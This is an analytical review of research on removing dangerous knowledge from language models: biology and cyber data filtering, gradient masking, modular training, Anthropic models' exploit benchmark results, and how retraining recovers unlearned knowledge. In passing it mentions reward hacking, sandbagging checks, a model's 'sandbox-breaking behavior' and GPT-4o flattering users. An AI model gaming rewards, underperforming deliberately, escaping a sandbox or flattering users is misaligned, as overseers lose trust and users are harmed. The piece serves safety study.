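To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training text for those terms. About 92% of documents contained few enough of them to go straight into the training set. A small classifier could check the rest, so that harmless documents that mentioned pathogens might be kept. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

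The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5% of the documents there.

A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology exam, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the exam, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives, and the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but not as low as models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles hidden states after training much as RMU does. The filtered models showed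 no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

We can learn little from those tests about how the filter affects the people it was most likely to hurt. The researchers also tested school and college biology but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP exam. In biology, the closest equivalent to Moussouris's defender is a virologist working on vaccines, and we don't know how useful a filtered model would be to one.

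Filtering held up well when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material. They trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text, and report that the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier defences had. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps, which took them about 17 hours on two high-end chips, isn't much for a serious attacker. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power, and point out that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make.

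The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract before the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

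A filter can also remove individual word fragments instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this on medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities. They report that their largest filtered models handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

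### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

A filter has no effect on text it fails to recognise. Gradient routing is meant to handle such mistakes better. A training example's gradient determines how the example changes the weights. Gradient routing blocks parts of the gradient so that chosen examples change only chosen weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and tried it on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the collection. They added extra neurons to some layers, used those neurons to store what the model learned from selected words in these stories, and deleted them after training. A few steps of ordinary training then repaired the damage to the model's performance on other stories.

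*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The method designates a small share of the weights in every layer as removable and sorts the training examples into three groups.

| Group | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget: clearly about the unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
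| Retain: clearly about something else | Kept only | Kept only |
| Unlabelled: everything uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero. The model was trained on the retain examples without using those weights, so it should still perform well on them.

A toy model with two weights shows how masking works. The model multiplies its input by $r + f$, where $r$ is a kept weight and $f$ a removable one, and training starts at $r = 1$ and $f = 0$. For a forget example with an input of 1, the correct output is 3, but the model gives 1. Ordinary training would raise both weights equally, to $r = 2$ and $f = 1$. Deleting $f$ would then leave an output of 2, so the model would keep half of what it learned. With masking, only $f$ can rise, and it ends up close to 2. Deleting it returns the output to 1, its value before training.

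Suppose the same example appears again after $f$ has reached 2, but this time the developer fails to label it. The model already gives the right output, so there is no error to correct, and neither the kept weight nor the removable one changes.

Something similar seems to happen in real models, and Cloud and colleagues call it absorption. In one experiment, they routed what a model learned about the word "California" to a single number in its hidden states. Oregon, Sacramento and other related names also became associated with that number, although the researchers hadn't routed them. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the removable weights, even when no mask forced it to.

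They measured the benefit by training a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million word fragments, had no label. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish fragments, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the kept weights. A filter with the same gaps would have let all of it through. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

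Spanish and English are easier to tell apart than most pairs of subjects, so a second experiment, on English Wikipedia, is more informative. Shilov and colleagues aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, from a model with 254 million weights. They compared masking with two ways of filtering the text. The mild filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

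Masking made the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It also slowed learning on general topics, which was equivalent to losing about 5% of the computing power. The masked model was worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the model trained with the mild filter, but better than the one trained with the strict filter. Even the mild filter did some harm in these subjects, because biology articles help a model learn them.

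The researchers then measured how much retraining each model needed to become as good at biology as a model that had never lost that knowledge.

| Method | Training steps | Biology text needed, word fragments |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Mild filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

So masking lasted about seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than the strict filter. All these results measure how well small models predict text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect masking to be as vulnerable as filtering to an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

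### One experiment with security papers

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included cybersecurity among the subjects they tried to isolate. Their method, GRAM, gives each subject its own module, a small block of extra weights in every layer. In the main experiment, training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared weights about half the time. A developer can switch each module on or off after training, so a single model could serve vetted security staff with the cybersecurity module on and everyone else with it off. Filtering the training data instead would require training a separate model for each group of users.

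The researchers trained the main model, which had 800 million weights, on about 16 billion word fragments of web text, code and general research papers. They also trained it on 40 million fragments about each of four subjects: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. For comparison, they trained separate models on filtered text. GRAM closely matched the filtered models, including at larger sizes of up to 5 billion weights.

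The compute ratio measures removal as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the removed subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means nothing was removed. When half of the labels were missing, the ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

GRAM clearly works better when labels are missing. But a ratio of 0.60 means that the model predicted the "removed" text as well as an ordinary model does three-fifths of the way through its training, so much of its ability to predict that text remained. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve at any subject mostly by learning general English, which would explain much of the remaining ability. In tests with complete labels, the ratio fell as the models grew.

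The main limitation for Moussouris's claim is how the researchers divided the text. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, with attack and defence mixed together. Ordinary code, including any flaws and repairs in it, went into the shared weights. Switching off the module would therefore remove knowledge of both attack and defence research but leave most of what the model had learned from code. The researchers' example of lost security knowledge is a sentence defining the success rate of attacks that trick a machine-learning model into misclassifying things, which has little to do with breaking into a server. They also measured only text prediction and didn't ask any model to find a flaw or write a patch.

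A smaller test with children's stories suggests that a stricter separation would weaken the model on unrestricted topics. When stories on the restricted topics could always change the shared weights, the compute ratio for all the other stories was 0.97. It fell to 0.90 when those stories could change only their own modules, so the model had been learning something generally useful from them. Learning probably transfers more between attack and defence texts than between children's stories on different topics. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

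### Why security text is harder to sort

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous material is a fairly small and specialised literature. A student can learn how cells divide without reading how to make a virus spread through the air. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* could therefore be imprecise without much harm to the models' general test scores. Shilov and colleagues put its precision at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

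Programmers, by contrast, publish flaws and repairs in the same places as ordinary code. The public history of the earlier program with the missing length check might include the repair, a note about the crash and the oversized test file. A model can learn careful programming from these records, but they also completely describe a vulnerability.

The record shows both a good repair and how to spot the flaw, so a filter that keeps or removes whole records cannot separate the two. Removing individual word fragments could help a little, because it could remove the note and the oversized file but keep the length check, although the model would then learn less about testing patches. None of these papers measures how much of this material an ordinary collection of code contains.

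The same record is also a problem for masking. In the toy model, suppose that a patch labelled as retain data requires an output of 3, as the attack example does. The model has to learn the patch with $f$ at zero, so training raises $r$ to 3. The model can then produce the attack output without $f$, so deleting $f$ does not remove the attack capability. If the developer labelled the patch as forget data instead, deleting $f$ would also remove the ability to write the patch.

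Reference works also support both attack and defence. *MiST* (2026) describes a security model trained partly on standard catalogues of software weaknesses, attack techniques and defences. These catalogues help a model connect attack patterns to detecting and analysing break-ins, and to red-team emulation, in which testers imitate a real attacker.

Identifying text about security in general is much easier. For *RedSage* (2026), another security model, researchers trained a classifier to recognise documents about cybersecurity, and it picked out about 125 million candidates. But a developer who wanted to remove only attack material would also have to decide what to do with proofs of concept. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of offensive and defensive tasks, places them on "the dual-use boundary", because some are far from a working exploit and others already contain much of the work needed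 to build one.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge that filtering training data works best when it removes text on an entire field of science or engineering. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit one of two closely intertwined abilities, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity.

Casper and colleagues also report that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found one attempt at filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. OpenAI released this model for download after fine-tuning copies of it to be as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of a filter matter a great deal, but developers often don't publish how much text they removed. Casper and colleagues give no separate result for cybersecurity, so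 we can infer little from this failure about whether attack text is harder to filter than other kinds.

### What a filter might still achieve

Earlier researchers found that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a few documents, and fails on general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. This hypothesis helps to predict what a cyber filter could do.

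Attack skill includes some precise knowledge, such as the steps for defeating a particular browser's protections, that appears in relatively few documents. But a model can learn to discover vulnerabilities, such as a missing length check, from thousands of ordinary bug fixes. If the hypothesis is right, removing detailed exploit write-ups from the training data would hurt exploit development more than discovery or patching, which is roughly what a developer would want.

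There are two reasons to expect less from filtering in practice. First, security work rarely depends on memory alone, since an agent usually has the source code and often a description of the flaw. The filtered biology models did well when they were given the relevant text, although finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than building an exploit from a description. Second, attack text is easy to get. *CyberDualEval* takes some of its tasks from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits that an attacker could also use to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues hope the high cost of good training text would slow an attacker down, but it may offer less protection in security than in biology.

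Researchers also disagree about whether filtering gets easier as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models would need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale and could tolerate labelling mistakes if the model had enough training. Both could be true, because the evidence Shilov and colleagues cite concerns documents written to manipulate a model, while Rathi and Radford studied ordinary medical text.

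No published experiment appears to have removed exploit write-ups from a model's training text, left the patches in, and tested the model on both attack and defense. Such an experiment would be expensive, because the model would have to be large enough to do both well when trained on unfiltered text. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attacking skill comes mainly from general reasoning, which is a plausible but untested prediction about filtered models.

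Even a perfect filter would cover only what a model learns by reading. Models also learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving programming tasks, and they could pick up attacking skills this way without seeing an exploit write-up. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the deletion method to this stage. In small test environments, the method eliminated "hacking", which here appears to mean exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring rather than breaking into computers. To use it against real hacking, a developer would have to decide which solved tasks had taught the model to attack, and a task that required finding and repairing a flaw would be as hard to label as the patch was. A developer could more simply leave such tasks out of training, as Anthropic did when it decided not to train on cyber tasks.

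## What happened when a developer held back cyber training?

Anthropic's 2026 models are the closest thing to a test of this approach in systems that are good at exploiting software. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, then left cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It also published scores for its Mythos models, which are stronger at exploitation. Anthropic didn't design these models as an experiment, so the comparisons are messy, but most of the tests required working exploits rather than answers to exam questions.

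### Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, according to Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It hasn't published the method. Anthropic was presumably aiming for selective capability, where cyber skill falls and everything else stays the same.

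The table compares Opus 4.7 with its predecessor. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported in open-source projects, so it indirectly measures what a defender needs. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and BrowseComp tests web search. The coding scores come from Tabbit's copy of Anthropic's launch table.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
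| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| CyberGym | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| BrowseComp | 83.7% | 79.3% |

Opus 4.7 was considerably better at coding than Opus 4.6, but its cyber score was about the same. It failed about 35% fewer SWE-bench Verified tasks and 23% fewer SWE-bench Pro tasks. If it had also failed 23% fewer CyberGym tasks, it would have scored about 80%, seven points higher than it did. Those seven points are a rough guess at how much Anthropic's efforts lowered the score, assuming that coding and cyber skills would otherwise have improved together.

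Even this guess is doubtful. Anthropic had earlier reported a CyberGym score of about 67% for Opus 4.6, so its figures for the same unchanged model differed by seven points between publications. The new model also scored more than four points lower on web search, presumably without any attempt to reduce that ability, so a new model can evidently score lower on a benchmark for ordinary reasons.

CyberGym is also a poor measure of success, because defenders need to reproduce known flaws too. A developer who wanted to hinder only attackers would want that score to rise along with coding ability. If Anthropic's efforts did hold the score down, they also limited a skill that defenders use.

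A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 faintly suggests that Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than its coding ability would predict. Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, while GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. But on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking tasks, Opus 4.7 averaged 48.6% and GPT-5.4 averaged 52.4%, according to The Decoder. That 3.8-point gap may mean little, because a 2.8-point gap between two other models on those tasks was within the margin of error. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 more heavily on security.

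### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic described a simpler policy for its next two Opus models, released in May and July. Quartz (2026) reports that the company deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a slightly weaker claim, that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks. Its training could still have included security problems that happened to appear among ordinary programming tasks.

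Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on five tests, with its separate safeguards switched off.

- OSS-Fuzz is a smaller version of the internal test that Carlini and colleagues used on Mythos Preview. The model gets one of about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about any particular flaw. The grades again run from a basic crash to full control of the program.
- Firefox 147, which Anthropic built with Mozilla, supplies 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. The model has to turn one of them into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. The test runs the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that would normally contain an attack. Each model gets 250 attempts.
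- ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the usual protections on. The model gets the vulnerable version and the patch, and collects up to 16 flags on the way from reaching the flawed code to running any code it likes. There are 410 runs, and in half of them the software urges a model that stops early to keep trying.
- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whole operations. The model has to carry out a series of dependent steps in a network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine scenarios.
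- ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a collaboration between UC Berkeley and three other research institutions, supplies known flaws and asks for working exploits. Anthropic's version had 869 flaws, each with an input that triggers it.

Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and its scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
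|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control | 0 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 245 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 222 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | Not reported |

Anthropic published its ExploitGym counts for these models only as a chart. The company says Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when each attempt could last two hours. Each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which is a weakness of the evaluation.

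Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at causing crashes in OSS-Fuzz. For full exploits, it closed 75% of the gap on ExploitBench, 55% on Firefox and 31% on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits, and SecurityWeek reports that the company presents this as deliberate.

If that is right, Anthropic produced roughly the model a defender would want. But the evidence that the two models are equally good at discovery is weaker than it looks. Three models with quite different exploit skills all crashed between 78.7% and 80.0% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. This looks like a ceiling, perhaps because the remaining targets contain no flaw that could reasonably be found. Epoch AI makes a similar point about early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, in which benchmark scores near the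 maximum hid a large difference in exploit skill. Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at discovery and still score about the same on this test.

Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence about discovery, since Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. This is a mistake, or at least loose wording, because the test supplies the crashes. Partial progress means gaining control of a register, a small storage location in the processor, which is an early stage of exploitation.

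The gap in exploitation, four full successes against thirteen, comes from a small sample. If the two models were equally good, their 17 successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in 20.

The Firefox gap of 90 exploits would be far too big to be chance if the 250 attempts were independent, but they probably aren't. A model can survey all the supplied crashes and choose the easiest, so many attempts may end in an exploit of the same flaw. *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier results, reports that this happened with Mythos Preview. Once Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws, full exploits fell from about 72% of attempts to 4.4%. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Opus 5 or Mythos 5, so the gap between them could largely be due to Mythos 5 exploiting one or two flaws more reliably.

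ExploitBench is the best of these tests for comparing exploit skill, because it assigns each flaw separately and no model has come near the maximum score. Opus 5 produced a quarter fewer full exploits on it than Mythos 5 did. The gap is therefore probably real, but it may be much smaller than it appears from the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz totals.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute found hardly any gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In each network, the model must exploit a chain of weaknesses to reach a goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Anthropic reprinted the findings in the Opus 5 card.

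The first simulation, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a company network. Opus 5 completed it in eight of ten attempts, a result the institute considered comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

Doing Life is similar but has some basic defences, including antivirus software on every machine. No model has finished it. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23 on its best attempt, but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and only Mythos Preview has finished it, in three of ten attempts. On average, Opus 5 got further in Cooling Tower than Mythos 5.

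The institute judged all three models similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once inside. This is the only outside evidence here on Opus 5's offensive skill, and it counts against the idea that holding back cyber training made the model much less useful to an intruder.

The results can be reconciled with Anthropic's. The institute's networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can make a lot of progress with known techniques and persistent effort, without defeating a browser's memory protections. A gap that appears mainly in difficult exploits would therefore barely show. CyScenarioBench fits this explanation less well, because it also tests long operations and Mythos 5 did clearly better on it. But it has responsive monitoring, whereas nobody acts on the alarms in the institute's networks, and nine scenarios is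 a small sample.

Apart from what the safeguards block, Opus 5 may therefore be almost as useful as Mythos 5 to a criminal who plans to break into badly maintained networks. The difference may be larger for someone who wants a new way to take over an up-to-date browser.

### Did the missing training cause the gap?

The natural explanation for Opus 5's weaker exploits is that Anthropic left out training that would have improved them. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness at cyber offence partly to this omission. The explanation is plausible because practice with feedback improves models at most tasks, and exploit development gives unusually clear feedback, since an exploit either works or doesn't.

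The comparison may not have a proper control group. The control would need to be a model that had received cyber training, and Anthropic doesn't specify in its account of the Opus 5 tests whether Mythos 5 had. According to the company, even Mythos Preview, which made 181 full exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test, had no explicit training in hacking.

Anthropic says that three models had no targeted cyber training, and they produced 22, 131 and 181 full exploits on the same test. If Anthropic's account is accurate, something other than targeted training must explain most of the difference, and it could also explain much of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

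Model size could explain why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploit development. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of weights in its models, but Opus 5 runs faster than Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and launched at half its price. Both facts would be consistent with Opus 5 being smaller. thezvi also refers to Mythos's "big model smell", slang for the qualities people notice in very large models. If Opus 5 is smaller and bigger models are better at long, fiddly tasks, it would trail at exploit development even if Anthropic had trained both models on identical data.

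A similar gap appears between Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model from June, and Opus 4.8, though neither had targeted cyber training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes Sonnet 5's performance as close to that of Opus 4.8, but its cyber ability as much lower than that of the Opus models. It solved 3.3% of CyScenarioBench, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8. Withholding targeted training can't explain why Sonnet 5 did so much worse. Unless Anthropic actively suppressed its cyber skill, the difference must come from size or from other parts of the training.

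Reluctance could also explain some of Opus 5's failures. Anthropic reports that it cooperates with misuse less than any other model tested, and switching off the separate classifiers doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, when the software prompted Opus 5 to continue after stopping early, its average rose only from 9.62 flags to 10.14, so stopping early doesn't seem to have lowered its score much. Anthropic's monitoring also found no cases in which the model deliberately underperformed. Neither result measures how often it declined to build an exploit, or built a weaker one than it could have.

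### What happened to defensive skill

Opus 5 is not obviously worse at programming, although Moussouris predicted damage to defensive skills. Anthropic reports large gains in coding over Opus 4.8, and scores comparable to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and higher on some. If holding back cyber training damaged the model's ability to repair software, the damage was too small to outweigh its other improvements.

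Anthropic's cyber results for Opus 5 include no test of patching security flaws. The system card's section on "secure and defensive coding" measures how often the classifiers block such work, not how well the model does it. These results therefore don't show whether a version of Opus 5 with cyber training would have written better security patches.

Opus 5 also kept most of the ability Moussouris was talking about, since it crashes programs nearly as often as Mythos 5. It is weaker than Mythos 5 in the later stages of exploit development, which her argument covers least. Ability in those stages can lag far behind the rest, as it already had in Opus 4.6.

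### How quickly exploitation improved anyway

Anthropic (2026) dated its card for Opus 4.8 to 28 May and its card for Opus 5 to 24 July. Opus 4.8 produced 22 full Firefox exploits and 2 full ExploitBench exploits, while Opus 5 produced 131 and 99. Opus 5 improved despite a policy of not training on cyber tasks, and Anthropic says that any cyber skill it has probably came from general improvements.

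This is what Zhuo and colleagues would expect. It is also a problem for any plan that relies only on withholding cyber training, because each new model would start with more exploit skill than the last unless the developer gave up general improvement.

Withholding cyber training might still delay offensive capability. In July, Opus 5 produced fewer Firefox exploits than Mythos Preview had in April, so on that test it was more than three months behind Anthropic's best model. A few months could help defenders if they used the same model to find and fix flaws in that time. On The Last Ones, though, Opus 5 had already caught up. Opus 5 may also be a smaller model, which would itself delay its capability, so the policy may explain only part of the gap on the Firefox test.

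The rise also doesn't prove that general ability and exploit skill are inseparable. Anthropic didn't teach Opus 5 to attack, but it also didn't report trying to reduce the skill, unlike with Opus 4.7. A method that targets a skill might still remove it, even if the model picked it up without being taught.

### Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Mythos 5.1 and the public Fable 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was about as good as Mythos 5 at causing crashes in OSS-Fuzz but better at every kind of exploitation in the table. It produced 222 full exploits on ExploitBench, more than twice Opus 5's total. It also succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on the Firefox test, so that test will be little help in comparing later models.

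Even then, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyber offence, where a model still depends on people to complete large operations. Anthropic said the model was getting closer to the upper tier, but that the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability.

Soon afterwards the Opus line seems to have caught up. Anthropic introduced CVE Rediscovery, a test in which models try to find 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the scores of Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, and of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* adds the score for Mythos 5.1 and results from the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. The coding results are for the Fable versions, which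 share their underlying models with Mythos.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 32.4% | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 81.3% |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 49.1% | 89.6% |

The better a model was at coding, the more flaws it rediscovered. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this order if discovery comes largely from programming ability. The flaws were all public before the test, so a model trained on more recent text might also have read about more of them. Mozilla's experience suggests that the improvement is not just memory. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in the company's own scans of Firefox.

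None of this shows whether Opus 5.5 still lags at exploitation. The best clue is an Anthropic footnote, reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), stating that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations. If those include the exploit tests, the gap between the two model lines had closed within four months of Opus 5's release.

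If Opus 5.5 did close the gap, the explanation depends on how Anthropic trained it, which Mediasat doesn't report. If Anthropic again left out cyber tasks, general improvement was enough to close the gap, and the policy delayed cyber capability by a few months at most. If Anthropic had dropped the policy, the result would be some evidence that cyber training matters.

### What a controlled comparison would need

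A developer could settle much of this by making two copies of a partly trained model. It would train one on exploit development and the other on ordinary programming tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. The copies would have the same size and the same earlier training, so neither factor could explain a difference in their scores. This would cost far less than training two models from scratch. To test active reduction as well, the developer could make a third copy and apply the method used on Opus 4.7.

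The developer would then have to measure defence as carefully as attack. All the copies would be given unfamiliar flaws to find, repair and exploit, and each repair would be checked against several ways of triggering the flaw. The tests would need to be hard enough that scores don't cluster near 80% again, and include enough separate flaws that one or two easy ones couldn't decide the result. To rule out refusals as the cause of low scores, the tester should use versions without refusal training, like the "helpful-only" models Anthropic already makes for internal use. Somebody other than the developer should grade the results.

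Training runs also vary by chance, so the comparison would need more than one pair of copies, and it would have to be repeated with a stronger starting model. If the copies without cyber practice fell equally far behind on exploits both times, and patched just as well as the others, a developer could reasonably expect to keep exploit skill down by choosing what to train on. If the gap shrank with the stronger model, withholding the practice would only delay the skill.

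## Does the separation survive when someone retrains the weights?

If a developer built a model that patches vulnerabilities well but exploits them badly, and then published its weights, anyone could keep training it and add the practice in exploitation that the developer had left out. The separation would last only as long as that training was too expensive or too difficult for the people who wanted it.

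### Why public weights are the strictest case

A company that runs its own model can add safeguards outside the weights. It can put a classifier in front of the model, watch for misuse, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that rate limits, access controls and monitoring stop working once people can run a model on their own machines.

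Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss, its downloadable model, because existing copies keep working. People were downloading the larger version more than three million times a month. Casper and colleagues also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open models specifically to disable their safeguards.

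Outsiders can sometimes retrain closed models too. Somebody might steal the weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, though those companies can inspect the training examples first.

Retraining is also a harder test than hostile prompting, because it changes the weights themselves, while a prompt can only draw out behaviour that the existing weights allow. If unlearning has left knowledge in the weights but blocked access to it, a user has to find wording that gets round the block, whereas retraining can remove it. Even so, according to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts.

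### Telling hidden knowledge from deleted knowledge

If an unlearned model starts answering hacking questions again after a little retraining, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the retraining may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) largely rule out the second explanation in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and then testing it on others.

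The facts must be independent of one another. One example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody can work out from the dates of other events. The test has four steps.

1. Divide a set of such facts at random into five equal parts.
2. Make the model unlearn all five.
3. Retrain it on four of the parts, 628 questions in all.
4. Test it on the 157 questions in the fifth part, which the retraining left out.

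If unlearning had deleted the facts, the model could do little better than guess in step 4, because the other four parts contain no clue to the answers. But if unlearning had only made the model bad at producing facts of this kind, retraining on four parts could undo that for the fifth part too.

Deeb and Roger checked the design with invented birthdays, split into five parts. A model that had not seen any of them before was trained on four parts and then scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, where guessing among four options would give 25%. So the retraining taught the model very little about the facts it left out.

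They measured the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The material to be forgotten was historical dates, general knowledge and questions from the WMDP exam. When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. A more aggressive use of RMU on the historical dates reduced accuracy on the material the model should have kept to 25%, but retraining still brought most of the dates back.

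The ratio slightly overstates recovery because a model gets some questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one scored 62% after retraining, the recovery rate would be 89%. Measured from the 25% expected by guessing, the unlearned model would have regained 37 of 45 points, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Shankar and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict unwanted text badly moves its weights in a new direction, rather than reversing the original training, and leaves most of its underlying representation of the subject intact.

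The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning. After unlearning by two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. If the same were true of skills, a developer might be able to remove exploit skill that a model learned in a late, specialised stage of training. But one artificial dataset is weak evidence for this. Removing skills this way also wouldn't help with a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill Anthropic attributes to general improvements.

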